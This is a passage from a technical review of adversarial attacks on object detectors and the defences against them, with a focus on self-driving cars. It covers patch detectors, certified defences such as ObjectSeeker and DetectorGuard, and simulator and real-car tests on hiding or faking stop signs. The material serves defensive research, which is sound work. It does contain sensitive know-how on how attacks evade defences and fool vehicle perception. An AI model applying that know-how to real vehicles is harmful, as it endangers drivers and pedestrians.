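A patch has to influence the detector strongly from a small area, which tends to produce unusually large activations inside the network. Zmask (2023) compares the activations in each area with their normal range on clean images, combines the results from shallow and deep layers, and masks the areas that stand out. An attacker can get round this by adding a penalty on large activations to the patch's objective, but the resulting patch is weaker. A false alarm masks a real object that produced large activations, and that may well be the object that is most important to detect.

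Other defences learn what clean images look like and flag regions that differ. NutNet (2024) trains an autoencoder on clean images only, splits each new image into blocks, and masks the blocks that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. DIFFender (2024) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, to locate the patch and fill in the area it covers.

The obvious way to evade these defences is with a patch that resembles the generative model's training data, which GAN-based naturalistic patches already partly do. The defences are also likely to raise false alarms on rare but real objects, such as an unusual vehicle or a person in costume. NutNet would mask these objects, while DIFFender would replace them with something plausible. Replacement could be worse, because nothing in the repaired image would show that an object had been there.

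Newer work extends patch defences to other settings. *SpaNN* looks for multiple patches by trying a range of thresholds instead of one. *PatchBlock* (2026) is a lightweight defence for small embedded devices. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) defends vision transformers by applying random transformations to suspicious parts of the input.

### Raising an alarm

An alarm alone leaves the hidden pedestrian undetected, so another system or a person has to respond. A car might brake or hand control to the driver, and a guard might check the camera.

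SCEME (2020) learns which objects tend to appear together and flags detections that don't fit the rest of the scene. The context-aware attack CAA could evade this check because it chooses false labels that suit the surroundings. The check could also wrongly flag a real cow on a motorway. PercepGuard similarly checks whether an object's label matches how its box moves over time, so it flags a "pedestrian" that moves like a car. To evade it, an attacker would have to choose a false label that matches the movement.

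Feng and colleagues detect adversarial patches by adding defensive patches to the image. An attack that hides a person usually lowers the score of the person's box below the detection threshold, but not to zero. For YOLO detectors, the defence therefore looks for boxes below the threshold that still score above 0.05 and adds a small "canary" nearby, such as a picture of a zebra. The canary is optimised so that the detector finds it in clean images but misses it when an adversarial patch is present, so a missing canary signals an attack. Feng and colleagues also optimise a "woodpecker", a pattern that counteracts the adversarial patch, and raise the alarm if the detector then finds a new person.

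Feng and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.964 across all their tests when both patterns are used, compared with 0.622 for LGS and 0.445 for SAC. On attacks that were not used to train the patterns, the score was 0.947. The check takes about a tenth of a second per image. It wrongly flagged 5.5% of clean images. At ten images a second, that would be a false alarm about every two seconds if the errors were evenly spread, so a real system would have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting.

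The adaptive attacks optimised patches against YOLOv8 and the defence together on 488 images. The patches evaded a single canary in a fixed position on 338 images and a fixed woodpecker on 228. No patch evaded the defence when the defender chose at random among six combinations of canary and position, or between two positions for the woodpecker.

That zero is doubtful, because a patch that beats the woodpecker on the left should also beat the random version whenever the woodpecker is placed there, which is about half the time. Either the test counted only patches that beat every position, or the attack on the random version was weaker than it could have been. Randomness may still help with video, since a patch that beats the defence in one frame could fail in the next.

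An attacker could instead try to push the hidden person's score below 0.05, so that the defence has nowhere to put a canary. Feng and colleagues tested this on 40 images and found that the patch had to be slightly larger than the person, on average, while ordinary hiding took a patch about a fifth of the person's area.

### Comparing two models

Self-driving systems often run several vision models on the same camera image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which traces the outline of each object. Two detections match if they have the same label and an IoU above a threshold such as 0.5. The consistency score is

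C = 2 · C_det · C_seg / (C_det + C_seg)

where C_det is the share of the detector's objects that have a match and C_seg is the same share for the segmentation model. If the detector reports ten objects, the segmentation model eight, and six match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and C is 0.67. A score below a chosen threshold raises the alarm.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving photographs. They attacked one model in each pair, using PGD over the whole image with a budget of 16. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random attacked image is rated more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%. Every pair exceeded 85%, and the best reached 99.9%.

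The best pairs had similar architectures. The attack transferred between the paired models but produced different false detections in each. Weaker perturbations were harder to detect. Chen and colleagues also report that the alarm caught a printed patch designed to make detectors miss traffic signs.

Their adaptive attack, on a different pair of models, also rewards agreement between the two models' raw candidate boxes. Its average consistency score was 0.52, compared with 0.34 for an attack that simply fooled both models and 0.91 for clean images. The AUC was still 95%. But the attack ruined almost every detection in the image, and a real attacker may want to hide only one pedestrian. If both models agree on ten objects and the attacker hides one of them from the detector, the score is still 0.95, higher than the average for clean images. Raising the alarm threshold enough to catch such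 an attack would also flag most clean images.

Chen and colleagues also compared their alarm with RobustDet, the defence that adapts a detector's filters to each image. They rebuilt RobustDet on Faster R-CNN because the original used SSD.

| | RobustDet | Consistency alarm |
|---|---|---|
| "Detection rate" | 19% | 99.9% |
| Model size | 643 MB | 350 MB |
| Images per second | 11 | 20 |

The alarm's detection rate measures how often it flags an attack, whereas RobustDet's mAP measures how closely its detections match the true objects under attack. RobustDet's mAP under attack was poor, at 6.2%, but the ordinary detector behind the alarm scored 0.18%. Even when the alarm correctly flags an attack, the car has almost no usable detections from that model.

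## Defences with proofs, 2020 to 2026

All the defences described so far are empirical. A certified defence comes with a proof, which for a detector usually concerns one object at a time. The proof might show that no square patch covering 1% of the image can stop the detector from reporting a particular dog, yet fail for a cat in the same photograph. Researchers therefore report certified recall, the share of all labelled objects in a test set for which the proof succeeds. This is a lower limit on recall under attack, because an object for which the proof fails may still be detected under every attack that anyone tries.

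Computing a patch certificate requires the unattacked image and the object's true bounding box. A car on the road has neither, so although it can run the defence, it cannot determine which of the pedestrians ahead the proof would cover.

### Taking the median of noisy predictions

In *Detection as Regression* (2020), Chiang, Curry and colleagues presented what they believed was the first certified defence for object detectors. It covers small changes spread over the whole image, with a limit on their L2 size. The defence adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs an ordinary detector on each, and reports the median of each output number, such as the position of a box's left edge.

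Let f be one of those output numbers, G the noise, σ its standard deviation, and h_p(x) the p-th percentile of f(x + G). For every perturbation δ with an L2 size below ε,

h_a(x) ≤ h_50%(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x), where a = Φ(−ε/σ) and b = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If ε equals σ, then a is Φ(−1), or 15.9%, and b is Φ(1), or 84.1%, so the median under attack must lie between the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles of the clean distribution. If those percentiles for the left edge are pixels 495 and 505, no perturbation of that size can move the reported edge outside that range.

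The proof of the upper limit uses the share of noisy copies in which the edge lies at or below pixel 505, which is 84.1% for the clean image. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise, but the old and new noise distributions overlap, which limits how much the share can change. By an earlier result on smoothed classifiers, Φ⁻¹ of the share can change by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ. Here Φ⁻¹(0.841) is 1 and the change is at most 1, so the new value is at least 0, which corresponds to a share of 50%. The edge is therefore at or below 505 in at least half the noisy copies of the attacked image, and so is the median. The same argument in reverse gives the lower limit of 495.

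Averaging the predictions would give a much weaker guarantee. If the image is 1,000 pixels wide and the average position of the edge is 500, the equivalent bound on the mean runs from 159 to 841. The range is this wide however close together the predictions for the noisy copies are, because the bound has to allow for a few predictions at the far sides of the image.

### Matching boxes across noisy copies

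Taking a median requires the same object to be in the same place in every list of detections, but detectors return lists of different lengths in no fixed order. If the detector finds a dog and a car in one noisy copy of an image and only the car in the next, the first entry may be the dog in one list and the car in the other.

Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes into bins by label and by position on a 3 × 3 grid, then order the boxes within each bin by location. They fill empty places with infinity. A missing box for a dog then affects only the bin for dogs in that part of the image.

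The percentile bounds give each side of a box a lowest and a highest possible position. Chiang and colleagues try all 16 combinations of these extremes to find the lowest IoU with the true box. They certify the detection if that IoU is above 0.5 and the label cannot change. For a box 100 pixels square, the lowest IoU is 0.64 if each side can move by 10 pixels, which is above the threshold, but falls to 0.49 if each side can move by 15 pixels, so the certificate fails.

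On COCO, with σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, the defence lowered YOLOv3's clean AP from 48.66% to 32.04%. The proof guaranteed an AP of only 4.18% under attack. Without the bins, and with boxes sorted by objectness, clean AP was 17.60% and guaranteed AP was 1.24%. These results depended on a network that removes most of the noise before detection, since YOLOv3 had not been trained on noisy images. Without that network, clean AP was only 9.49% even with the best sorting and binning.

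The attack budget is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual in this research, an L2 change of 0.36 spread evenly over a 416 × 416 colour image alters each value by about 0.13 on the 0-to-255 scale. The defence adds noise with a standard deviation of about 64 on the same scale.

Chiang and colleagues also tested other perturbation budgets on 500 images, using a high confidence threshold at which the smoothed detector found 16.07% of objects. With a budget equal to σ (ε = 0.25), certified recall was 10.79%, about two-thirds of that figure. Precision fell by more than half, from 89.30% on clean images to a certified 41.39%, because the calculation counts every extra box an attacker might be able to create.

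When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector with DAG, recall fell by only 1.1%. They concluded that the detector was probably far more robust than the guarantee showed. That may be right, but their attack may have been too weak to test it, because it estimated each gradient from five noisy copies of the image, while the defence uses 2,000. Tramèr and colleagues had averaged over 40 random draws per step to break ME-Net, a randomised classifier defence.

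Running the detector 2,000 times per image is also too slow for live video. At 54 milliseconds per run, a typical speed for YOLOv4, one image would take nearly two minutes. Even with 2,000 copies, the percentiles are only estimates, so each bound holds with 99.999% confidence rather than certainty.

### Checking a detector against a robust classifier

Patches can change pixels by any amount, so a limit on the overall size of a change is little help against them. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) instead limits how much of a network's evidence a patch can affect. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a classifier whose internal features each depend on an area only 33 pixels square. Neighbouring areas start 8 pixels apart, so a patch 32 pixels square can affect at most (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8 features across and 8 down, or 64 of the 2,304 features in a 416 × 416 image.

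The classifier slides a window over the features and adds up the evidence for each type of object, counting negative evidence as zero. To hide an object, the most a patch can do is remove the evidence from the features it affects. If an object's features supply 100 units of evidence and the patch affects 30 units, at least 70 remain. DetectorGuard marks the places where the total passes a threshold, then compares the marks with the detector's boxes:

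- If a box covers the marks, it accepts the box.
- If a cluster of marks has no box, it raises an alert and withholds all detections for that image.
- If a box has no marks, it still accepts the box, so objects that the classifier misses do not lower clean accuracy.

For each allowed patch position, the proof sets the evidence that the patch could affect to zero and tests whether a cluster of marks remains inside the object's true box. If a cluster remains for every position, an attacker who makes the detector miss the object will trigger an alert. The certificate covers only objects that the detector finds in the clean image, and either an alert or a box over part of the object counts as a success.

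Xiang and Mittal tested their defence on VOC against patches covering 0.6% of the image. It lowered YOLOv4's clean AP from 92.9% to 92.4% and raised a false alert on 4.0% of clean images. Certified recall was 24.6% for patches far from the object, 18.6% for patches close to it, and 7.5% for patches on it. Replacing YOLOv4 with a simulated detector that made no mistakes on clean images raised these figures only to 28.6%, 20.7% and 8.3%, so the main weakness was the classifier.

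DetectorGuard took 54.2 milliseconds per VOC image on two graphics processors, almost the same as YOLOv4 alone. It would take about twice as long on one processor.

### Masking half the image at a time

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for a robust classifier. It draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones across the image. For each line, it masks one side and runs the detector, then does the same for the other side. This gives 120 masked images, plus the original.

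If a patch lies on the right half of a bus, a vertical line just to the left of the patch gives a view in which the mask covers the whole patch but leaves part of the bus visible. The detector's output for that view doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, because the view contains none of the attacker's pixels. The defence doesn't require knowledge of the patch's shape, size or position.

An object usually appears in many of the masked views, so ObjectSeeker has to remove duplicate boxes without letting an attacker exploit that step. It deletes a box found in a masked view only if a box with the same label from the original image covers more than 60% of its area. It then groups similar boxes from those left and replaces each group with one box large enough to contain the whole group.

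The proof has to show that this process cannot remove every box on the object. Let m be a box found in a patch-free view, t the object's true box, and |·| the area of a region. If m survives, the final output covers at least as much of the object as m did. If a box from the original image replaces m, that box must cover more than this share of the object:

(0.6 · |m| − area of m outside t) / |t|

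Suppose the object covers 10,000 pixels and m covers 5,000, all inside the object. Any replacement must cover more than 3,000 of the object's pixels, or 30%. If 1,000 pixels of m lay outside the object, the guarantee would fall to 20%. The object gets a certificate if, for every allowed position of the patch, some patch-free view provides a good enough box.

The table compares the two patch defences on YOLOR, a one-stage detector, against a square patch covering 1% of the image. All figures are percentages. Xiang and colleagues set the detectors' confidence thresholds so that clean recall was 80% on VOC and 60% on COCO. Xiang and Mittal used different detectors, patch sizes and definitions of "far" and "close", so their own results are not directly comparable with these.

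| Dataset and defence | Clean AP | Certified recall, patch far away | Certified recall, patch close | Certified recall, patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, none | 94.3 | – | – | – |
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| COCO, none | 70.3 | – | – | – |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 69.6 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

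ObjectSeeker had higher certified recall than DetectorGuard for every patch position, but slightly lower clean AP. Its certificates also guarantee the correct label, which DetectorGuard's do not. The last column matters most for patches that people hold or wear. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall was the same against a patch anywhere in the image as against a patch on the object. The guarantee therefore covers only 18.0% of VOC objects when the attacker can choose the patch's position. No defence could protect the 9.7% of VOC objects and 47.2% of COCO objects that are smaller than the patch, since the patch could hide them completely.

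ObjectSeeker's extra protection takes a lot of computation. When limited to less than about 20 times the computation of an ordinary detector, it had lower certified recall than DetectorGuard. Xiang and colleagues report that eight graphics processors made ObjectSeeker 6.6 times faster, and that with further optimisations it could process 25 VOC images a second. That speed might be possible on a server but probably not on a small drone.

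### Outside the guarantee

ObjectSeeker's main results count an object as detected if the output covers any part of it. When Xiang and colleagues required more of the object to be covered, certified recall fell sharply for patches on the object but stayed fairly stable for patches elsewhere. A box covering the whole image would pass either test, although it would give almost no information about where the object is. A variant of ObjectSeeker guarantees an IoU above 0.5, with a certified recall of 48.3% on VOC and 37.8% on COCO, but only for patches far from the object.

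Patch size also affects ObjectSeeker's certified recall. A patch covering 20% of its target, the default in *AdvScene*, takes up 1% of the image only if the target fills 5% of it. On a nearby pedestrian who fills a quarter of the image, the same design would take up 5% of the image. ObjectSeeker can still run against larger patches, but it certifies a smaller share of objects as the patch on them grows. A full set of adversarial clothes could leave hardly any of the person visible in a patch-free view.

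Several patches are harder to certify than one because the number of possible positions multiplies. For two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, Xiang and colleagues combined pairs of masks and reported a recall of 5.1% with the patches on the object. They tested 200 images and only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions. A proof has to cover every pair of positions, so this figure is an estimate, not a certificate. Xiang and Mittal's results for two patches are also estimates, based on 50 images and a sixteenth of the position pairs.

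Neither patch defence guarantees protection against patches that make a detector report objects that aren't there. DetectorGuard accepts boxes that its classifier does not support, and ObjectSeeker keeps every box from the original image and adds others from the masked views. A patch that creates a false pedestrian could therefore still make a car brake. Xiang and Mittal suggest checking each box with another robust classifier, but describe this as an empirical defence. The certified precision of median smoothing does account for false boxes, but only those caused by small changes across the image.

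An attacker could also trigger DetectorGuard's alerts deliberately. The classifier has a lower limit on the evidence at each feature but no upper limit, so a patch on an empty wall could in principle add enough evidence to look like an object that the detector has missed. DetectorGuard withholds all detections for an image when it raises such an alert. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could hand control to its driver after an alert, but an attacker might then be able to force a handover with a poster. This would count as a successful defence under the certificate, even though the attacker had disabled the detector.

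### How far certified detection has come

In July 2026 Lébé and colleagues, who developed LipSSD, described certified defences for object detection as "still at an early stage". Limiting how fast a network's output can change has produced certificates for image classifiers and, more recently, for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. Lébé and colleagues say box regression, IoU matching and NMS make these certificates difficult to extend to detectors. For example, if two overlapping boxes score 0.80 and 0.79, changing one score by 0.02 can reverse their order. NMS then keeps the other box, and the reported position jumps.

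Lébé and colleagues knew of only one earlier detector of this kind, and it had no certificates. Its developers tested it on noise and blur, using maritime images with two classes of object.

A certified AP of 4.18% and a certified recall of 18.0% fit the description "early stage", but those results date from 2020 and 2022. Lébé and colleagues left certified defences out of the scope of their study, so their use of that description is only weak evidence about certified detection in 2026.

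## Tests on whole driving systems, 2022 to 2026

AP and certified recall both measure a detector's output on single images. A car receives many images a second and runs other software between the detector and the brakes, so a miss in one image need not cause a crash. *SoK* (2022), a review of 53 papers on the security of AI in self-driving, calls the lack of tests on complete driving systems the field's most serious methodological gap. The reviewers simulated attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and the results for the detector often contradicted those for the car.

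### Between the detector and the brakes

A tracker links detections of the same object from frame to frame and predicts where the object will appear next. It usually starts a track only after the detector finds an object in H frames in a row, and deletes the track only after R misses in a row. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) give typical settings in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* Baidu's Apollo driving software uses H = 4 and R = 6, and the open-source Autoware uses H = 3 and R = 5. One research tracker uses R = 40, which is two seconds at 20 frames a second.

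Attackers can also target the tracker. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Tracker Hijacking, an attack that alters only a few frames but causes a lasting tracking failure.

Many self-driving cars combine the camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Lidar may detect a pedestrian the camera misses, but it helps much less with reading signs. Combining sensors also creates a new weakness, because the car has to match data recorded at the same moment. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* describes attacks that delay one sensor's data and proposes a method for detecting them, which scored an AUC of about 95% on recorded driving data.

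The planner then decides whether to brake. A car at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 35 mph (15.6 metres a second), that is about 20 metres with hard braking at 6 m/s², or 36 metres with gentler braking at 3.4 m/s². An attack that hides a stop sign only once the car is within 10 metres works too late, because the car should already be braking.

### Missing half the frames

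Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 35 mph with a camera taking 20 frames a second. The camera takes 32 frames as the car goes from 45 to 20 metres away from the sign, and the detector misses the sign in 16 of them. Suppose also that the tracker follows Apollo's rule, which starts a track after four detections in a row and deletes it after six misses in a row, and that the car brakes at 20 metres only if it has a track then. The last column assumes that the car never deletes a track before it passes the sign.

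| Order of the 32 frames | Apollo's rule | Tracks never deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating, with a track from further away | Brakes | Brakes |
| Alternating, with no earlier track | Does not brake | Does not brake |
| 16 misses, then 16 detections | Brakes | Brakes |
| 16 detections, then 16 misses | Does not brake | Brakes |

The attack's success rate is 50% in every row. If frames were independent, the tracker would take 30 frames on average to start a track and 126 to lose it, so the car would have a track about 81% of the time in the long run. Real misses tend to cluster because neighbouring frames show the sign from nearly the same angle and distance. This clustering makes it easier both to start a track and to lose one.

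### Stop signs in a simulator

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested three published attacks on stop signs (RP2, SIB and FTE) in five combinations with four detectors. They printed the signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector missed them in nine distance bands. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections at those rates. The car had a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller of the type used in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

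The attacks hid the signs in about 45% of frames on average, but the car never ran a stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The tracker was always tracking the sign before the car reached its braking distance. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames when the car was 15 to 20 metres from it.

RP2 had the highest average success, 71.2%, but much of that figure is not due to the attack. Five of the nine distance bands lie beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 could not detect even an unaltered sign, yet they count as almost complete successes. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

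Wang, Luo and colleagues then developed SysAdv, a redesign of the attacks for a moving car. A sign of real width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the number of frames showing the sign at width s is proportional to 1/s², so widths near 50 pixels occur four times as often as widths near 100. Earlier attacks trained on all sizes equally. SysAdv samples sizes in their real proportions, and only from distances at which the detector can detect the sign and the car still has room to stop.

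The table shows how well the attacks hid the sign and the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line. It omits speeds at which the car did not reliably stop for an ordinary sign.

| Attack | Success, all distances | Success, distances that affect stopping | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% at 25 mph |
| The same with SysAdv | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
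| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph |
| The same with SysAdv | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
| The same with SysAdv | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The 10% result needed an extra smoothness penalty. Average success over all distances rose by about 18 percentage points, while the share of runs in which the vehicle passed the stop line rose by about 72 points.

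The zero rates for the original attacks depend on the car's settings. At 35 mph with braking at 3.4 m/s², the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 made the car run the stop sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracking rule and 50% with Autoware's. With braking at 6 m/s², both figures were zero. Deleting frames independently may also have made the car look safer than it was, because this breaks up long sequences of misses.

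Attacks on pedestrian detection were more effective than attacks on stop sign detection. Xu and colleagues' adversarial T-shirt, designed without a model of the car, caused a collision in about 47% of simulated runs across three detectors and three speeds. SysAdv raised the collision rate to about 82%. In these tests, the patch was pasted digitally onto real video, so the results don't account for effectiveness lost through printing and the movement of cloth.

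### Cars that remember signs

Attacks on commercial cars usually have to transfer from other detectors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported in 2019 that altered speed-limit signs could consistently fool one commercial car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They used two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to make RP2, SIB and FTE patches, which they stuck on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

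Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested each combination three times. Two succeeded every time, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and the other 28 always failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

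Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars kept signs in memory. They displayed a sign in front of each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there.

Memory makes hiding a sign harder, because one successful detection on the approach is enough for the car. It makes faking a sign easier for the same reason. Wang, Xie and colleagues express both effects as formulas. Let fᵢ be the attack's average success in distance band i, n the number of bands, and m the number of separate chances the car has to memorise the sign:

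hiding success = Π fᵢ^(m/n)

faking success = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

A car has m = d/(vt) chances to memorise a sign, where d is the distance at which it can first detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to memorise a sign. With five chances and a 50% attack success rate at each, hiding a sign succeeds 3.1% of the time and faking one succeeds 96.9% of the time.

On filmed stop signs, applying the hiding formula lowered white-box success from 56.8% to 6.6% for RP2, from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE and from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB. In transfer tests on six other detectors, the three attacks' average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. The version of SIB that fakes signs fooled far fewer individual frames than the hiding version, but the faking formula gives it a success rate of 87.6% in the white-box test and 64.2% in transfer. The formulas treat the chances of success at different points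 in an approach as independent. If an attack tends to succeed or fail throughout an approach, hiding is easier than they predict and faking is harder.

Memory can't explain all the failed attacks on real cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Poor transfer from the surrogate detectors probably accounts for much of the difference. The tests also took place on the roof of a car park at 5 mph, a speed at which a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 35 mph it takes about three seconds, so a car on a real road would have far fewer chances to detect the sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the cars, and nobody has yet tested their prediction about fake signs on real cars.

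### A defence that changes its detector

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, tested a defence both on images and in a simulated car. AdROD relies on an attacker being unable to optimise a patch for a detector that keeps changing. A hypernetwork, which is a network that produces another network's weights, turns random numbers into small updates to an ordinary detector:

Θ′ = Θ + BA

Θ is a layer's original weight matrix, and B and A are thin matrices whose product has a rank of at most 4. Generating B and A takes about 10 million parameters, compared with 635 million for generating all the weights of a small YOLO model. AdROD also shuffles each image's pixels within 4 × 4 blocks, in an order set by the same random numbers, and each new detector learns to detect objects in the shuffled images. Training uses only clean images.

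AdROD has two modes. AdROD-I runs ten generated detectors on every frame. It keeps their confident boxes and the ten uncertain boxes on which the detectors disagree most, because a patch rarely suppresses an object equally in all ten detectors. AdROD-II normally runs only the original detector and a tracker. If a tracked object suddenly disappears for three frames, it tries the generated detectors one at a time until one finds the object.

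AdROD-I processes 5.4 frames a second on a small on-board computer. AdROD-II processes 68.7 frames a second on the same computer when there is no attack, and an average of 13.9 under attack. AdROD-I lowers AP50 on clean COCO images from 56.2% to 54.1%.

In an outdoor test, a printed SysAdv patch on a stop sign hid the sign from the undefended detector in every frame between 8 and 4 metres away. The patch's average success rate over the whole approach was 2.5% against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II. A separate vehicle-security challenge used a wider camera view, so the sign looked smaller. There, two versions of the patch succeeded in 72% and 76% of frames without a defence, 22% and 31% with AdROD-I, and 34% and 35% with AdROD-II.

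Wu, Guo and colleagues compared AdROD-I with five other defences on photographs with digitally added patches. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of four of the ten attacks.

| Defence | Stop sign, SysAdv | Person, square patch | Traffic light, small patch | Car, fixed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 58.7 | 44.3 | 91.3 |
| JPEG compression | 75.1 | 56.7 | 42.4 | 89.5 |
| LGS | 52.1 | 29.8 | 16.7 | 64.8 |
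| SAC | 72.8 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 64.4 |
| Jedi | 65.5 | 33.2 | 26.1 | 88.2 |
| ObjectSeeker | 65.1 | 33.6 | 29.0 | 91.3 |
| AdROD-I | 19.5 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 24.7 |

SAC made no difference to the stop-sign result, though it did best on the traffic light, where the patch was the square noise SAC was trained on. The attackers had optimised these patches against the undefended detector. In a separate test, attackers who knew AdROD's generator but not its random numbers raised their success rate on stop signs from 19.5% to at most 25.7%.

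That result may underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve. Patches optimised against ten generated detectors were less effective than patches optimised against two, although averaging over more random draws should represent the defence more accurately. The ten-detector patches also had success rates of only 22% to 33% against the original detector, so the optimiser may have failed to find a good patch.

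### Stopping in time

Wu, Guo and colleagues then put the detector in control of a simulated car in OpenCDA, a driving system connected to the CARLA simulator. The car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. Without a defence, it missed more stops as its speed increased. With either version of AdROD, it missed none up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it still missed none with AdROD-I but occasionally missed one with AdROD-II, because AdROD-II had too few frames to establish a track.

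AdROD-II missed more stops at 40 km/h when the detector ran only 5 to 10 times a second, but AdROD-I still missed none. This is encouraging for AdROD-I, whose measured speed of 5.4 frames a second falls within that range. But 40 km/h is 25 mph, the lowest speed in Wang, Luo and colleagues' main tests. The car also needed only three detections to stop, which favours any defence that restores detection in an occasional frame. The driving test compared AdROD only with an undefended car, so it doesn't show whether the other five defences would also have stopped the car.

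Driving tests of defences are rare. Wang, Luo and colleagues left them to future work in 2023, as did Wang, Xie and colleagues a year later. Three other papers from 2025 and 2026 come close, but AdROD is the only one of the four that reports whether a car with a defended object detector stops:

- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested adversarial training and other defences with OpenPilot and YOLO, but concentrated on recognising road signs and estimating the distance to the car ahead.
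- *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) examines whether automatic emergency braking and human drivers can compensate when patches fool OpenPilot. These safeguards act after the detector has failed.
- Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, in *AD2*, attacked driving agents in CARLA and measured how far they got and how many collisions and traffic offences they caused. They also built an attack alarm, but these agents go from camera images to driving decisions without a separate object detector.

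### What scores on single images leave out

Average success over frames overstates the effect of a hiding attack when the sign is hidden mostly in frames too early or too late to affect braking, or when the car stores signs it has already detected. It understates the effect of an attack that makes the detector miss a sign just before the braking point, or one that fakes a sign in only a few frames. Scores based on the car's planned path can also mislead. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a study of patches against four driving planners, a patch of random texture had a 100% attack success rate on one planner without changing its collision rate.

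The same scores can understate how well a defence works. An attack that still hides a sign in 31% of frames, as in the vehicle-security challenge, leaves 69% in which the car can detect it, and a car with memory may need only one second of those frames to remember the sign. But to stop fake signs, a defence has to prevent every false detection that the car could memorise. AdROD does not try to stop attacks that create false objects.

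Single-image scores also don't measure delay. Wu, Guo and colleagues found that the detector took 96.6 times as long to run with the ObjectSeeker defence as without it. Their on-board computer would then process about 0.7 images a second, and a car travelling at 25 mph would cover 16 metres between images, more than the roughly 10 metres it needs to stop when braking at 6 m/s².

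## Common tests for attacks, 2024 to 2026

Because driving tests are rare, most claims about attacks still rest on scores from single images. These scores are hard to compare because, as Nguyen and colleagues found, nearly every paper uses a different setup. Papers differ in which detectors they attack, whether they use all or part of a dataset, whether they target every class or only one, and how many queries they allow the attacker.

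### Results that do not compare

In the DPAttack paper, a patch attack succeeds only if the detector returns no boxes for the image. ShiftAttack moves boxes, and its success rate includes an object only if the object has lost every correct box and also has a badly placed box with the right label. A 60% success rate therefore describes different events in the two papers. The test images vary too. OSFD was tested on a sample of 2,000 photographs from VOC 2012, while most other attacks were tested on VOC 2007 or COCO.

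Earlier attempts at a common test were narrow. Du and colleagues ran 13 attacks on 18 detectors, but only two of the attacks had been designed for detectors rather than classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues blame this on missing source code and, where code exists, conflicting software requirements. They used open-source attacks for their own evaluation.

The perturbation budget ε means different things in different attacks. In EBAD it limits the total change to any pixel value, while in CAA it limits only the change in each step, so the total can exceed ε. OSFD produces a change of 7 when ε is set to 5. Winter and colleagues measured how much each setting changed the VOC 2007 test images, with pixel values from 0 to 255. LPIPS, in the last column, measures visible difference.

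| Attack | Setting | Largest change to a pixel value, on average | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 10 | 10 | 0.11 |
| EBAD | 30 | 30 | 0.40 |
| EBAD | 50 | 50 | 0.62 |
| CAA | 10 | 43.5 | 0.13 |
| CAA | 30 | 56.1 | 0.31 |
| OSFD, made on YOLOv3 | 5 | 7 | 0.20 |
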